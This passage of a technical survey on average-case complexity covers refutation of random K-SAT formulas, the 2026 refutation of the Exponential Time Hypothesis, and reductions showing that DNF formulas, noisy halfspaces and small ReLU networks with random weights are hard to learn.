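and above that ratio it shrinks exponentially as n grows. For general K the ratio is about 2^K·ln 2, or 709 clauses per variable for K = 10. *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates*, a 2026 paper on proof length, uses the same count for longer clauses. With 2^K·n clauses, the expected number is at most (2/e)^n, which is about 5 × 10^(−14) for 100 variables.

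Random 3-SAT formulas become unsatisfiable somewhat below 5.19 clauses per variable. *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction* (2026) cites a proof by Vorobyev that the change happens at or below 4.268. Between 4.268 and 5.19, the expected number of solutions is misleading. With 1,000 variables and 4,500 clauses, nearly every formula has no solution, but a few have so many that the expected number is about 10^40. *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (2026) explains OpenAI's recent proof that every clause length has a sharp threshold.

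The formulas in the K-SAT assumption lie far above these thresholds. If K = 10 and n = 1,000, then n³ clauses amount to a million per variable, and a random formula is almost certainly unsatisfiable. But someone can build a satisfiable formula by picking a secret assignment, drawing random clauses and discarding those the assignment violates. This discards only about one clause in 1,024, so the result looks much like a random formula. A refuter must never call such a formula unsatisfiable, so it needs proof that a formula has no solution before it rejects one.

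### Feige's hypothesis

Uriel Feige made the best-known assumption of this kind in 2002, to show that certain optimization problems are hard to approximate. He hypothesized that no efficient algorithm refutes random 3-SAT formulas with Cn clauses, however large the constant C. In *Strong Refutation for Random Quantum 3-SAT at Constant Density*, Chan and Xu (2026) call a version of this hypothesis a central conjecture in average-case complexity. Their version is about strong refutation, which requires the algorithm to certify that every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction ε of the clauses.

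The K-SAT assumption is stronger than Feige's in that it posits hardness with more clauses, which can only help a refuter, but weaker in that it allows K, the clause length, to be large. An algorithm that broke one assumption would therefore not obviously break the other.

Feige's hypothesis yields only lists of Cn examples. The 2013 paper on halfspaces relied on this hypothesis, so it ruled out only learners that see few examples.

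### Refuting a formula with enough clauses

A simple algorithm refutes random 3-SAT formulas with 2n² clauses. The variable x₁ appears without negation in about 3n of them and with negation in another 3n. If x₁ is false, the 3n clauses in which it appears without negation shrink to random clauses with two literals. The expected number of assignments that satisfy all of these is at most 2^n·(3/4)^(3n) = (27/32)^n, which is tiny for large n. The algorithm can check in polynomial time whether these two-literal clauses are satisfiable. It then does the same for x₁ = true. If neither set of clauses is satisfiable, the formula has no solution.

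Spectral algorithms need fewer clauses. They bound what all 2^n assignments can achieve at once, by means of a single number computed from a matrix. Take K = 4 and write true as 1 and false as −1. For a clause on variables i, j, k and l, let b be −1 if it negates an odd number of them and 1 otherwise. The product of its four literals is then b·x_i·x_j·x_k·x_l. The algorithm builds a matrix A whose rows and columns stand for pairs of variables, and for each such clause it puts b in row (i, j) and column (k, l). For an assignment x, let y be the vector of all n² products x_i·x_j. Then

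yᵀAy = the sum, over all clauses, of the product of the clause's literals.

The vector y has n² entries of ±1, so its squared length is n². The sum is therefore at most ‖A‖·n², where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. An algorithm can compute ‖A‖ in polynomial time. For a random formula with at least n² clauses, ‖A‖ is about √(m/n²), up to logarithmic factors, so the sum is at most about n·√m. This is a small fraction of m once m is well above n². With fewer than n² clauses, the bound is useless because a single nonzero entry in A makes ‖A‖ at least 1, so the bound is at least n², which is more than the number of clauses.

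This controls products of literals, but clauses are ORs, so they must first be written in terms of products. A clause fails exactly when all of its literals are −1, so the product of the factors (1 − literal)/2 is 1 if the clause fails and 0 otherwise. Expanding it gives 2^(−K) times a sum of 2^K terms, where one term is the constant 1 and the others are signed products of literals. If matrices like A certify that each of these products averages to nearly zero over the clauses, then every assignment violates about 2^(−K) of the clauses. For K = 4 that is one clause in 16, so no assignment satisfies the formula.

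The product of all K literals is the hardest to control and requires about n^(K/2) clauses. When Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz wrote their paper, the best algorithms needed n^1.5 clauses for K = 3 and n^⌈K/2⌉ for larger K. In 2015 Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer lowered the requirement for larger odd K to about n^(K/2). In October 2026 Chan and Xu still gave about n^1.5 clauses as the requirement for strongly refuting random 3-SAT in polynomial time.

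The K-SAT assumption concerns formulas with far fewer clauses than known algorithms need. For K = 100, known algorithms need about n^50 clauses, while the assumption with f(K) = √K is that n^10 are too few. For n = 1,000, these numbers are 10^150 and 10^30. A new algorithm that refuted random 100-SAT formulas with n^40 clauses would be a major advance, but it would not contradict the assumption even for this f.

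### Why known methods stop at n^(K/2)

Seven patterns of literal values satisfy a 3-SAT clause. Suppose an algorithm tests whether the literals of every clause could take four of these patterns, 100, 010, 001 and 111, with probability 1/4 each. Any two of the three literals are then distributed like independent fair coin tosses. Two clauses that share one or two variables therefore never contradict each other, so the algorithm has to follow long chains of overlapping clauses to find an inconsistency.

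The same works for longer clauses, using all patterns with an odd number of true literals. Any K − 1 of the literals are then independent. Chan and Xu explain that this local independence determines how many clauses spectral and semidefinite methods need. If t is the largest number for which some distribution on satisfying patterns makes every t literals independent, the methods need about n^((t+1)/2) clauses. For K-SAT, t is K − 1, which gives n^(K/2).

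The strongest general family of such methods is the sum-of-squares, or Lasserre, hierarchy. Its algorithms try to assign a number to every low-degree polynomial in the variables, as if it were the polynomial's average over satisfying assignments. The numbers must be consistent with the clauses, and the number for the square of any polynomial must be nonnegative. If no such numbers exist, the formula is unsatisfiable. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz cite a proof that even sub-exponentially large relaxations in this hierarchy cannot refute random K-SAT formulas with n^(K/2−ε) clauses, for any ε > 0.

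A similar lower bound holds for resolution, a proof system whose only rule infers (A OR B) from (A OR x) and (B OR NOT x). A refutation ends with the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies. When a Davis-Putnam algorithm, a classic type of satisfiability solver, reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, its steps amount to a resolution refutation. Random K-SAT formulas with n^(K/2−ε) clauses have only exponentially long resolution refutations, so these solvers cannot refute them efficiently.

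*Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) contains a version of the usual argument for linear equations modulo 2. Each proof step adds two earlier equations, so every derived equation is the sum of a group of the original ones. The final contradiction, 0 = 1, is the sum of a group whose variables all cancel, which in a random system must be large. Since one step can at most double the size of a group, some step must produce a medium-sized group, whose sum still contains a number of variables proportional to n. Resolution proofs that involve so many variables at once must be exponentially long.

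This argument also exposes a weakness of the evidence, since a lower bound for resolution does not rule out a different kind of algorithm. Gaussian elimination can represent a long equation on a single line, and it solves such systems quickly. Daniely notes that random XOR formulas have exponentially long resolution refutations, yet Gaussian elimination easily recognizes the ones that are fully satisfiable. The October 2026 paper on clauses of length log n extends the evidence to a stronger proof system, in which the lines of a proof may contain gates that count modulo a fixed number.

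Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz also point to a theorem of Johan Håstad. Håstad proved that if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can distinguish satisfiable K-SAT formulas from formulas in which no assignment satisfies much more than a fraction 1 − 2^(−K) of the clauses. The best assignment for a long random formula satisfies about that fraction, which is 99.9% for K = 10. Håstad's hard formulas resemble random ones in this respect, but they come from a reduction and may have structure that random formulas lack.

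### Trading time for clauses

An algorithm with more time can manage with fewer clauses. The Kikuchi method replaces the pairs of variables in the matrix above with sets of ℓ variables. It puts an entry where two sets differ in exactly the variables of some clause. The matrix has about n^ℓ rows, so the method takes time n^(O(ℓ)). Up to logarithmic factors, it needs

n·(n/ℓ)^(K/2−1)

clauses. *Strongly Refuting Random CSP without Literals* (2026) extends the method to formulas without random negations, and for ordinary random formulas it recovers the best known dependence on ℓ.

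Any constant ℓ lowers the number of clauses needed by only a constant factor, so no polynomial-time version of the method improves the exponent K/2. To refute 100-SAT formulas with n^10 clauses, (n/ℓ)^49 must be about n^9, so ℓ must be about n^0.82. The running time is then exponential in roughly n^0.82, which is far less than 2^n but far more than any polynomial.

### Short witnesses

In 2006 Feige, Kim and Ofek proved that random 3-SAT formulas with about n^1.4 clauses almost always have short, easily checked witnesses of unsatisfiability, but nobody knows how to find these witnesses efficiently.

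The witness uses spectral methods, which with this many clauses can already certify that, for every assignment, single literals and products of two literals average to nearly zero over the clauses. If an assignment satisfies the formula, no clause has three false literals. Together, these facts imply that about three quarters of the clauses have exactly one true literal and about a quarter have three, so almost every clause has an odd number of true literals.

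The witness also lists many small groups of clauses in which each variable appears an even number of times. Multiplying all the literals in such a group cancels the variables and leaves only the signs from the negations. If every clause in the group had an odd number of true literals, the product would be 1. The product is −1 in about half of all such groups, so at least one clause in each of those must have an even number of true literals. If the witness lists enough non-overlapping groups with product −1, more clauses must have an even number of true literals than the spectral bound allows.

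For a million variables, and leaving out constant and logarithmic factors in the rows with n^1.4 and n^1.5, the stages for random 3-SAT are:

| Number of clauses | For n = 1,000,000 | What is true from there on |
|---|---|---|
| 4.268n | 4.27 million | Almost every formula is unsatisfiable |
| 5.19n | 5.19 million | The expected number of solutions is below 1 |
| n^1.4 | 250 million | Short witnesses exist |
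| n^1.5 | 1 billion | Spectral algorithms refute efficiently |
| 2n² | 2 trillion | Checking both values of one variable is enough |

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz suggested that the resolution bounds might indicate that random formulas have no short refutations of any kind. This is false for random 3-SAT formulas with between n^1.4 and n^1.5 clauses, which have short witnesses of unsatisfiability even though all their resolution refutations are exponentially long. The K-SAT assumption is not affected, because it only requires that efficient algorithms cannot find a refutation.

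Some recent work assumes that short witnesses of unsatisfiability do not exist. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* uses a version of the random K-SAT hypothesis in which refutation is hard even for Arthur-Merlin protocols, where a powerful but untrusted prover helps a randomized verifier. No such version can hold for 3-SAT with n^1.4 clauses, because Feige, Kim and Ofek showed that short witnesses exist there.

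### The assumption that failed

The broader assumption behind the 2014 paper by Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz covered random formulas for every predicate, including many that no one had studied. Roughly, the assumption was that no efficient algorithm does better than one standard semidefinite program whenever a random formula has too few constraints for short resolution proofs. The three researchers considered this the main weakness of their approach.

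Constraints that take the majority of 99 literals show why the 2014 assumption failed. The standard program considers only pairs of variables. Consider a distribution in which all 99 literals are false with probability 1/100, and otherwise a random set of exactly 50 is true. Each literal is true half the time, and any two are independent, but the majority is true 99% of the time. The program therefore cannot rule out an assignment that satisfies 99% of the constraints, even though the best assignment for a long random formula satisfies little more than half. At n² constraints, resolution refutations of these formulas are still exponentially long. The assumption implied that no efficient algorithm could do better than the standard program.

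Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer found a general algorithm for refuting random formulas. It works with about n^(t/2) constraints if no distribution on the predicate's satisfying patterns makes every t literals independent. More generally, with that many constraints it certifies that the patterns in the constraints are nearly t-wise independent under any assignment.

For majority, t = 4 is enough, so the algorithm needs about n² constraints. Let s be the number of true literals in a constraint minus the number of false ones. Four-wise independence forces the average of s² to be 99 and the average of s⁴ to be at most 3·99², or 29,403. In the distribution that fools the standard program, the all-false pattern alone contributes 99⁴/100, or about 960,000, to the average of s⁴, which is far above this bound. Together, the conditions on s² and s⁴ imply that s is negative at least one time in twelve,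 so no assignment can satisfy more than about 92% of the constraints.

The same 92% figure and n² constraint count apply to majorities of any odd number of literals. The 2014 assumption was therefore false, because it required the number of constraints needed to beat the standard program to grow as ever higher powers of n as the constraints got longer.

The failure of the broader 2014 assumption showed that long resolution proofs are a poor guide to which formulas are hard. Resolution is bad at counting, and majority constraints involve only counting. Local independence is a better guide, and by that measure K-SAT is close to the hardest case, because its satisfying patterns allow any K − 1 literals to be independent. The new algorithm needs n^(K/2) clauses for K-SAT, which is easily compatible with the narrower assumption. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz used that assumption to recover most of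 the 2014 results. The 2014 paper had concluded that intersections of any growing number of halfspaces are hard to learn, but the K-SAT assumption implies this only when the number grows faster than log n.

Local independence does not always predict hardness either. In quantum 3-SAT, each constraint forbids a random direction in the eight-dimensional state space of three quantum bits, instead of one of eight patterns. Chan and Xu found an efficient algorithm that refutes random instances with only a constant number of constraints per variable, which disproves the quantum version of Feige's hypothesis. Local independence would suggest that about n^1.5 constraints are needed, because quantum constraints also have solutions in which every two bits look independent. The algorithm looks for pairs of constraints that share a single quantum bit and shows that such a solution must noticeably violate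 some of them. This works because quantum constraints need not commute, meaning that the order of measurement can matter. Ordinary clauses always commute, so the algorithm does not carry over to 3-SAT.

### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a worst-case conjecture that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables. The algorithms known at the time were consistent with it. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, mentions one from 1985 that takes about 1.618^n steps.

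In October 2026 AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently disproved the hypothesis. OpenAI announced its proof on 26 October, and Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared the next day. An internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies formalized their results in the proof checker Lean. For every fixed K, the algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a K-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses in time

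(n + m)^(O(1)) · 2^(O(n·log log n/√(log n))).

Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since published an elementary 18-page proof that the hypothesis is false.

The exponent is only slightly sublinear in n. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) describes a recursion in which each level squares the size of the structure it works on and reduces the exponent by a constant factor. The recursion can have only about log log n levels, so together they reduce the exponent by a factor that is a power of log n. If we ignore the hidden constant, the exponent is about 0.66n for 2^100 variables and 0.13n for 2^10,000 variables.

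The algorithms have no practical use at present. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points* estimates that no algorithm of Anthropic's type can beat the older methods on general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables.

The new algorithms do not contradict the K-SAT assumption, because it only rules out polynomial-time algorithms. They can refute random formulas, since they decide whether any formula is satisfiable, but they still take time 2^(n^(1−o(1))). The Kikuchi method is faster on the formulas in the assumption. On 100-SAT formulas with n^10 clauses, for example, it takes much less time, exponential in about n^0.82. The new algorithms are faster than the Kikuchi method when the number of clauses is proportional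 to n, as in Feige's hypothesis, but that hypothesis also rules out only polynomial-time algorithms.

### Learning and training bounds that lost their premise

Some results on learning and training did depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis or a stronger variant. Their premise is now known to be false, but Computational Complexity stresses that the lower bounds may still be true.

In *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, Goel, Klivans, Manurangsi and Reichman proved lower bounds on the time needed to train small networks to within a given error. Some of these bounds assume the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that it takes exponential time even to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from formulas in which every assignment violates a constant fraction of the clauses. An algorithm that decides 3-SAT can also distinguish these, so the gap version was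 refuted too. The paper's NP-hardness results, which cover networks with a single ReLU, do not depend on this hypothesis.

Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that brute-force training of ReLU networks is essentially optimal when the data have few dimensions. Backurs, Indyk and Schmidt had used the strong version of the hypothesis to derive near-quadratic lower bounds for kernel methods and for computing a network's gradients. The strong version implies the ordinary one, so it is false too.

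Many bounds of this kind can be repaired with a slightly weaker assumption. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt stated in 1990. The paper proves that this hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict this. If a polynomial-time reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with s variables and clauses into a problem of size about s^b, the hypothesis rules out algorithms that solve the problem in time 2^(L^(1/b−ε)) on inputs of size L. The old hypothesis gave nearly the same bound, without the ε. The gap version survives in a similar form, so training bounds based on it may also be recoverable with slightly smaller exponents. Bounds that depend on logarithmic factors in the exponent are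 harder to repair.

The repair works for the sharper result of Blanc and colleagues on learning from few examples. If an efficient learner needed only n^(1−ε) examples, trying every labelling of them would solve satisfiability in time 2^(n^(1−ε)), up to a polynomial factor. A randomized version of the Satisfiability Hypothesis therefore rules out efficient learning from n^(1−ε) examples. This is weaker than the original result, which ruled it out for some constant multiple of n.

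Cavalar and colleagues' lower bound for monotone formulas also changes only slightly. Their reduction produces learning problems of size N = 2^(O(√n)), so a learner running in time N^((log N)^(1−ε)) would solve satisfiability in time 2^(O(n^(1−ε/2))), which the randomized hypothesis excludes. The repaired bound still rules out every polynomial-time learner that outputs a monotone circuit.

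## From random K-SAT to small neural networks

If the K-SAT assumption is true, even networks with one narrow hidden layer are hard to learn. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proved this using a hardness result for DNF formulas. DNF formulas with any constant number of terms can be learned efficiently, but under the K-SAT assumption, no efficient learner exists once the number of terms grows faster than log n, for example as log² n, even if the learner may output any rule.

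The proof converts a K-SAT formula into labelled examples. If the K-SAT formula is satisfiable, some small DNF formula labels all of the examples correctly. If it is random, the labels are uniformly random. An efficient learner could be used to distinguish these cases, and so to refute random K-SAT formulas.

### From clauses to labelled lists

An assignment that satisfies a formula makes every clause in it true, so the formula itself supplies examples with only one label. Adding randomly generated clauses does not help much, because the assignment satisfies most of those too (seven out of eight if K = 3). But a long list of random clauses almost always contains at least one that the assignment violates. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz therefore use lists of q clauses as examples:

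1. Cut the formula into blocks of n clauses.
2. Go through each block in order and keep every clause that shares no variable with the clauses already kept, until there are q of them.
3. Toss a coin for each list. On heads, keep the list and label it 0. On tails, replace it with q fresh random clauses that share no variables, and label it 1.

If some block yields fewer than q clauses, the procedure stops and outputs "satisfiable". This almost never happens with a random formula. The first n/(2K) clauses of a block together contain at most n/2 variables, so each one shares no variables with earlier clauses with probability at least about 2^(−K). This leaves a number of clauses proportional to n, which is far more than q when n is large.

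If the formula is random, the kept lists and the fresh lists have the same distribution, so the label is random and independent of the list. If an assignment ψ satisfies the formula, the lists with label 0 contain no clause that ψ violates, while a fresh list contains such a clause with probability 1 − (1 − 2^(−K))^q. The rule "output 1 if ψ violates some clause in the list" then fits all the labels if q is large enough.

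The required q depends heavily on K. For K = 3, the probability that a given assignment violates none of 100 random clauses is less than two in a million. For K = 10, the assignment violates a random clause with probability only 1/1,024, so the same reliability requires about 13,700 clauses. To make all m labels correct, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz choose q to be at least 2^(K+2)·log m.

### Writing an assignment as a DNF formula

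A learner for DNF formulas expects strings of bits, so the lists need an encoding. Each clause is encoded as 2n bits, one for each variable and one for each negated variable. The bit is 0 if the clause contains that literal and 1 if it does not. A list of q clauses takes 2nq bits, which is the input length in the version of the reduction in *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator*. The original encoding also records the position of each literal within its clause and takes 2Knq bits.

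An assignment makes exactly n of the 2n literals true, and it violates a clause exactly when the clause contains none of those n literals. In the encoding, this happens exactly when n particular bits are all 1, so a single term, the AND of those bits, tests for a violation. The OR of q such terms, one for each clause in the list, outputs 1 exactly when the assignment violates at least one of the clauses.

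Suppose there are four variables, each clause has two literals, and each list has two clauses. The assignment ψ makes x₁, x₂ and x₄ true and x₃ false. If the bits stand for x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, NOT x₁, NOT x₂, NOT x₃ and NOT x₄, in that order, the literals that ψ makes true are at positions 1, 2, 4 and 7.

| Clause | Encoding | Bits 1, 2, 4, 7 | Does ψ violate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ OR NOT x₂ | 0111 1011 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | No |
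| x₃ OR x₄ | 1100 1111 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | No |
| NOT x₁ OR x₃ | 1101 0111 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Yes |
| x₂ OR NOT x₄ | 1011 1110 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | No |

Let the top two clauses be a list from the formula, with label 0, and the bottom two a fresh list, with label 1. Write a₁, …, a₈ for the bits of a list's first clause and b₁, …, b₈ for those of its second clause. The DNF formula for ψ is

(a₁ AND a₂ AND a₄ AND a₇) OR (b₁ AND b₂ AND b₄ AND b₇).

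It outputs 0 on the list from the formula and 1 on the fresh list, as it should. The 1 was somewhat lucky, because with only two clauses per list, ψ violates a clause in just 7 out of 16 fresh lists. With more variables and 50 clauses per list, ψ would satisfy every clause in only about one in 1.8 million fresh lists.

Each of the 16 possible assignments gives a different DNF formula of this shape. A learner receives only the bits and the labels and in effect has to determine which half of the bits matters.

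### Why f has to grow without bound

The class of DNF formulas must be hard for every polynomial-time learner, even one that reads N^100 bits of examples, where N is the length of an input. By the earlier refutation argument, the list of examples must be longer than the learner can read. To rule out learners that read N^d bits, the proof starts with n^(d+2) clauses. Each group of n clauses gives one example, so there are n^(d+1) examples. If q is at most log² n, then N is only slightly larger than n, so n^(d+1) examples with random labels are enough.

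The proof therefore needs a clause length K for which random formulas with n^(d+2) clauses are still hard to refute. Under the K-SAT assumption, such a K exists for every d, because the exponent f(K) grows without bound. If f never exceeded 10, the same proof would rule out only learners that read up to about N^8 bits.

This also explains why the number of terms has to grow faster than log n. For a fixed d, the proof uses a fixed K, and a constant multiple of log n terms is enough. But the constant is about 2^K, and K has to increase with d. A single class that is hard for every polynomial-time learner therefore needs ω(log n) terms, which is more than any constant multiple of log n.

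DNF formulas are hard to learn even when their total size is only n^ε, for any constant ε > 0. This is because a formula can use only the first n^(ε/2) of its n variables, and a time bound that is polynomial in n is still polynomial in n^(ε/2). Boosting would turn a weak learner into a strong one, so no efficient learner can guarantee even an error of 1/2 − 1/n^c, for any constant c.

The theorem does not cover learners that can query the label of any input, since the reduction would need ψ to answer their queries. Such queries seem to help. Servedio describes several algorithms that use them to learn DNF formulas with k terms in time polynomial in n and 2^k. This is polynomial in n when k is at most a constant multiple of log n, which is just below the number of terms in the hardness theorem.

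### From DNF formulas to networks

A depth-2 network with one hidden neuron per term can compute a DNF formula, so depth-2 networks with ω(log n) hidden neurons are hard to learn if the K-SAT assumption holds.

Swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns the target into an intersection of q halfspaces, so intersections of ω(log n) halfspaces are also hard to learn. This is far fewer than the n^c halfspaces in Klivans and Sherstov's lattice-based result.

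These results fix the depth and the number of hidden neurons, while the weights and inputs are worst-case. In the hard networks, every hidden-layer weight is 0 or 1. The difficulty comes from which weights are 1, because that pattern can encode any assignment.

The inputs are much less ordinary, because exactly K bits in every block of 2n are 0. If the bits were uniformly random, each term would be true with probability 2^(−n), and a learner that always answered 0 would almost always be right. More generally, as Servedio reports, Verbeurgt found an algorithm that learns DNF formulas with polynomially many terms on uniform inputs in time n^(O(log(n/ε))). The theorem is therefore no reason to think networks of this size are hard to learn on uniform inputs.

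Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz did prove hardness with uniform inputs for agnostic learning, where the labels are worst-case instead of the inputs. Under the K-SAT assumption, it is hard to agnostically learn parity functions. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) notes that ReLU networks with O(n) hidden neurons can compute every parity function. An agnostic learner for these networks would have to do at least as well as the best parity function, up to ε, so it cannot be efficient under the same assumption.

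*On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025) uses the DNF theorem to show that regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, are also hard to learn. The paper also notes that other average-case assumptions imply that DNF formulas are hard to learn when the number of terms grows arbitrarily slowly.

### From DNF formulas to a single neuron

A network with no hidden neurons is a halfspace, which is learnable by linear programming when every label is correct. The DNF theorem implies that halfspaces are hard to learn in the agnostic setting, where some labels may be wrong.

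Suppose a DNF formula with 50 terms is true on half of the inputs. At least one of its terms must be true on at least 1% of the inputs, and no term is true where the formula is false. Predicting the formula's value with that term is therefore wrong at most 49% of the time. An agnostic learner for single terms, with ε = 0.5%, would have to find a rule that is wrong at most 49.5% of the time. It would therefore be a weak learner for DNF formulas, which boosting would turn into a strong one. So if DNF formulas are hard to learn, single terms are hard to learn agnostically, and so are halfspaces, since every term is a halfspace.

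This result is not very strong, though, because the best term is barely better than guessing, and its error approaches 50% as the number of terms grows. Even a learner that was wrong only 1.001 times as often as the best halfspace might then do no better than a coin toss on these data, so the argument does not rule it out. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz left open the problem of ruling out learners whose error stays within a constant factor of the best.

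### Halfspaces with a few wrong labels

Daniely solved this problem with a different assumption, about random XOR constraints. In K-XOR, each constraint requires the XOR of K literals to be true. Gaussian elimination quickly recognizes formulas that are fully satisfiable, so the assumption concerns formulas that are only mostly satisfiable:

For some constants c > 0 and η < 1/2, and for every K, no efficient algorithm can distinguish random K-XOR formulas with n^(c·√K·log K) constraints from formulas in which some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − η of the constraints.

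In a long random formula, no assignment satisfies much more than half of the constraints. The best known algorithms need about n^(K/2) constraints to certify this. For K = 10,000 and c = 1, the assumption is about formulas with roughly n^921 constraints, far fewer than the roughly n^5,000 that these algorithms need.

Under this assumption, no efficient learner can guarantee an error of at most 1/2 − 1/n^c, for any constant c, even if some halfspace has an arbitrarily small constant error. For instance, even if some halfspace classifies 99.9% of the examples correctly, no efficient learner can guarantee 50.1% accuracy. This holds even when every input is a vector of 1s and −1s.

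Earlier NP-hardness results had similar error figures, but only for learners that had to output a halfspace or another restricted kind of rule. According to *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017), any proof from standard worst-case assumptions would probably still need such a restriction. Daniely's theorem covers learners that may output any efficiently computable rule.

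To prove it, Daniely has to make a halfspace compute an XOR, which a halfspace in the original variables cannot do. Write true as 1 and false as −1. The XOR of K literals depends only on their sum, because the sum determines how many are true. For K = 100, the sum can be any even number from −100 to 100. If the literals behave like coin tosses, the sum lies between −30 and 30 about 99.8% of the time. This range contains 31 even numbers, and a polynomial of degree 30 can take any values at 31 points. So some degree-30 polynomial in the literals equals their XOR on about 99.8% of the constraints, whereas matching it on every constraint would need degree 100.

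A polynomial is a weighted sum of products of variables. If the input lists all products of up to 30 coordinates, a polynomial of degree 30 becomes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, and its sign is a halfspace. In general, the degree has to be some constant multiple of √K, so the new input has about N = n^(C·√K) coordinates for a constant C. The assumption allows n^(c·√K·log K) constraints, which is N^((c/C)·log K). This exponent grows without bound as K increases, so for any polynomial-time learner, some K gives more examples than the learner can read.

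The literals have to behave like coin tosses under the best assignment, but they might not if the formula is not random. Daniely therefore first checks that every small set of literals occurs together in about as many constraints as it would in a random formula. If the check fails, the formula is not random and no further steps are needed. If it succeeds, the sums behave as required under every assignment.

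Grouping the constraints at random then makes the best halfspace's error small. Suppose some assignment satisfies only 60% of the constraints. If we combine the constraints at random into groups of 1,001, the assignment satisfies a majority of the constraints in all but about one group in ten billion. The sum of a group's 1,001 polynomials has the sign of the majority almost everywhere, and its degree is no higher than that of the individual polynomials. If the formula is random, the groups are still random.

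Daniely also uses a stronger version of the assumption, in which K may be any fixed power of log n and formulas with n^(cK) constraints are still hard. Learning is then hard even when the best halfspace's error is as small as 2^(−(log n)^(1−ν)) for any constant ν > 0, which is smaller than any fixed power of 1/log n. This is fairly close to the limit of the best known algorithms, which beat guessing when that error is at most about (log n)/n.

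Daniely proved, without any hardness assumption, that no efficient statistical-query algorithm does better than guessing in this setting, even when the correctly labelled examples lie at least a certain distance from the halfspace's boundary. A statistical-query algorithm can obtain the average of any quantity over the data, up to a small error, but has no access to individual examples. Most known learning algorithms have a statistical-query version.

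In these theorems, the inputs, the halfspace's weights and the choice of which labels are wrong are all worst-case. The inputs matter a great deal. When they are uniformly distributed, an earlier algorithm by Daniely achieves error at most 1 + ε times that of the best halfspace, for any constant ε > 0.

### The hope that typical weights are easy

A hardness theorem about a class of networks guarantees only that some networks in it are hard to learn. *Benign Loss Landscapes* notes that gradient descent fails on some parity functions, but most might still be easy to learn. The weights of real networks often look more like random numbers than like weights chosen to encode a satisfying assignment, so one might hope that typical weights have some property that makes learning easy.

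Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, showed that this hope fails if the learner must cope with arbitrary inputs. They considered networks with m hidden ReLU neurons, whose outputs the network adds up and then limits to the range from 0 to 1:

h(x) = min(1, max(0, w₁·x) + … + max(0, w_m·x)).

Here w₁, …, w_m are the weight vectors of the hidden neurons, and m is about log² n, although any ω(log n) would do. The weights are random. Each can be drawn independently from a normal distribution or a uniform distribution on an interval around 0, or set to r or −r with equal probability. The weight vectors can also be drawn from a uniform distribution on a sphere or a multivariate normal distribution.

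The learner succeeds if its average squared error is at most 1/10 with probability at least 3/4 over the random weights and its own coin tosses. (Always answering 1/2 gives a squared error of 1/4 on labels of 0 and 1.) It has to do this for every input distribution, including distributions that depend on the weights. Daniely and Vardi proved that if the K-SAT assumption holds, no efficient learner succeeds for any of these weight distributions.

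This is an easier task than PAC learning, where an opponent chooses both the weights and the inputs. The results based on K-SAT and K-XOR differ in what they leave to the opponent:

| Result | Depth and width | Weights | Inputs | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz | Depth 2, ω(log n) hidden neurons | Worst-case | Worst-case | All correct |
| Daniely | One neuron | Worst-case | Worst-case | A small, worst-case share is wrong |
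| Daniely and Vardi | Depth 2, ω(log n) hidden neurons | Random | Worst-case, may depend on the weights | All correct |

### Turning worst-case weights into random ones

The proof starts with another way to express a K-SAT formula as a network. An assignment violates a clause exactly when the negations of the clause's K literals are all true. Daniely and Vardi encode this condition as a vector with one coordinate for each variable and a final coordinate of −(K − 1). A variable's coordinate is 1 if the variable has to be true, −1 if it has to be false, and 0 if it does not appear in the clause.

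In the toy example, an assignment violates the clause NOT x₁ OR x₃ if x₁ is true and x₃ is false, so the clause's encoding is (1, 0, −1, 0, −1). The neuron's weights are the assignment ψ, written as (1, 1, −1, 1), followed by a 1. ψ violates this clause, and the weighted sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the ReLU neuron outputs 1. ψ satisfies the clause x₁ OR NOT x₂, which has the encoding (−1, 1, 0, 0, −1). The sum is then −1, so the neuron outputs 0. Each clause in a list gets its own neuron with the same weights. The result is a simple convolutional network, which applies one set of weights to many parts of its input.

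These weights are all 1 or −1, but the learner is not given them. To make them look random, we draw a normally distributed number z for each coordinate, multiply the weight by z and divide the input by z. For example, a weight of −1 and an input of 1 become −0.5 and 2 when z is 0.5. Their product is still −1, so the network's output does not change. A normal distribution is symmetric around 0, so the new weight is normally distributed whether the old one was 1 or −1. We can therefore transform the inputs without knowing the weights, and the new examples fit a network with normally distributed weights. A learner for such random networks would also learn the original one.

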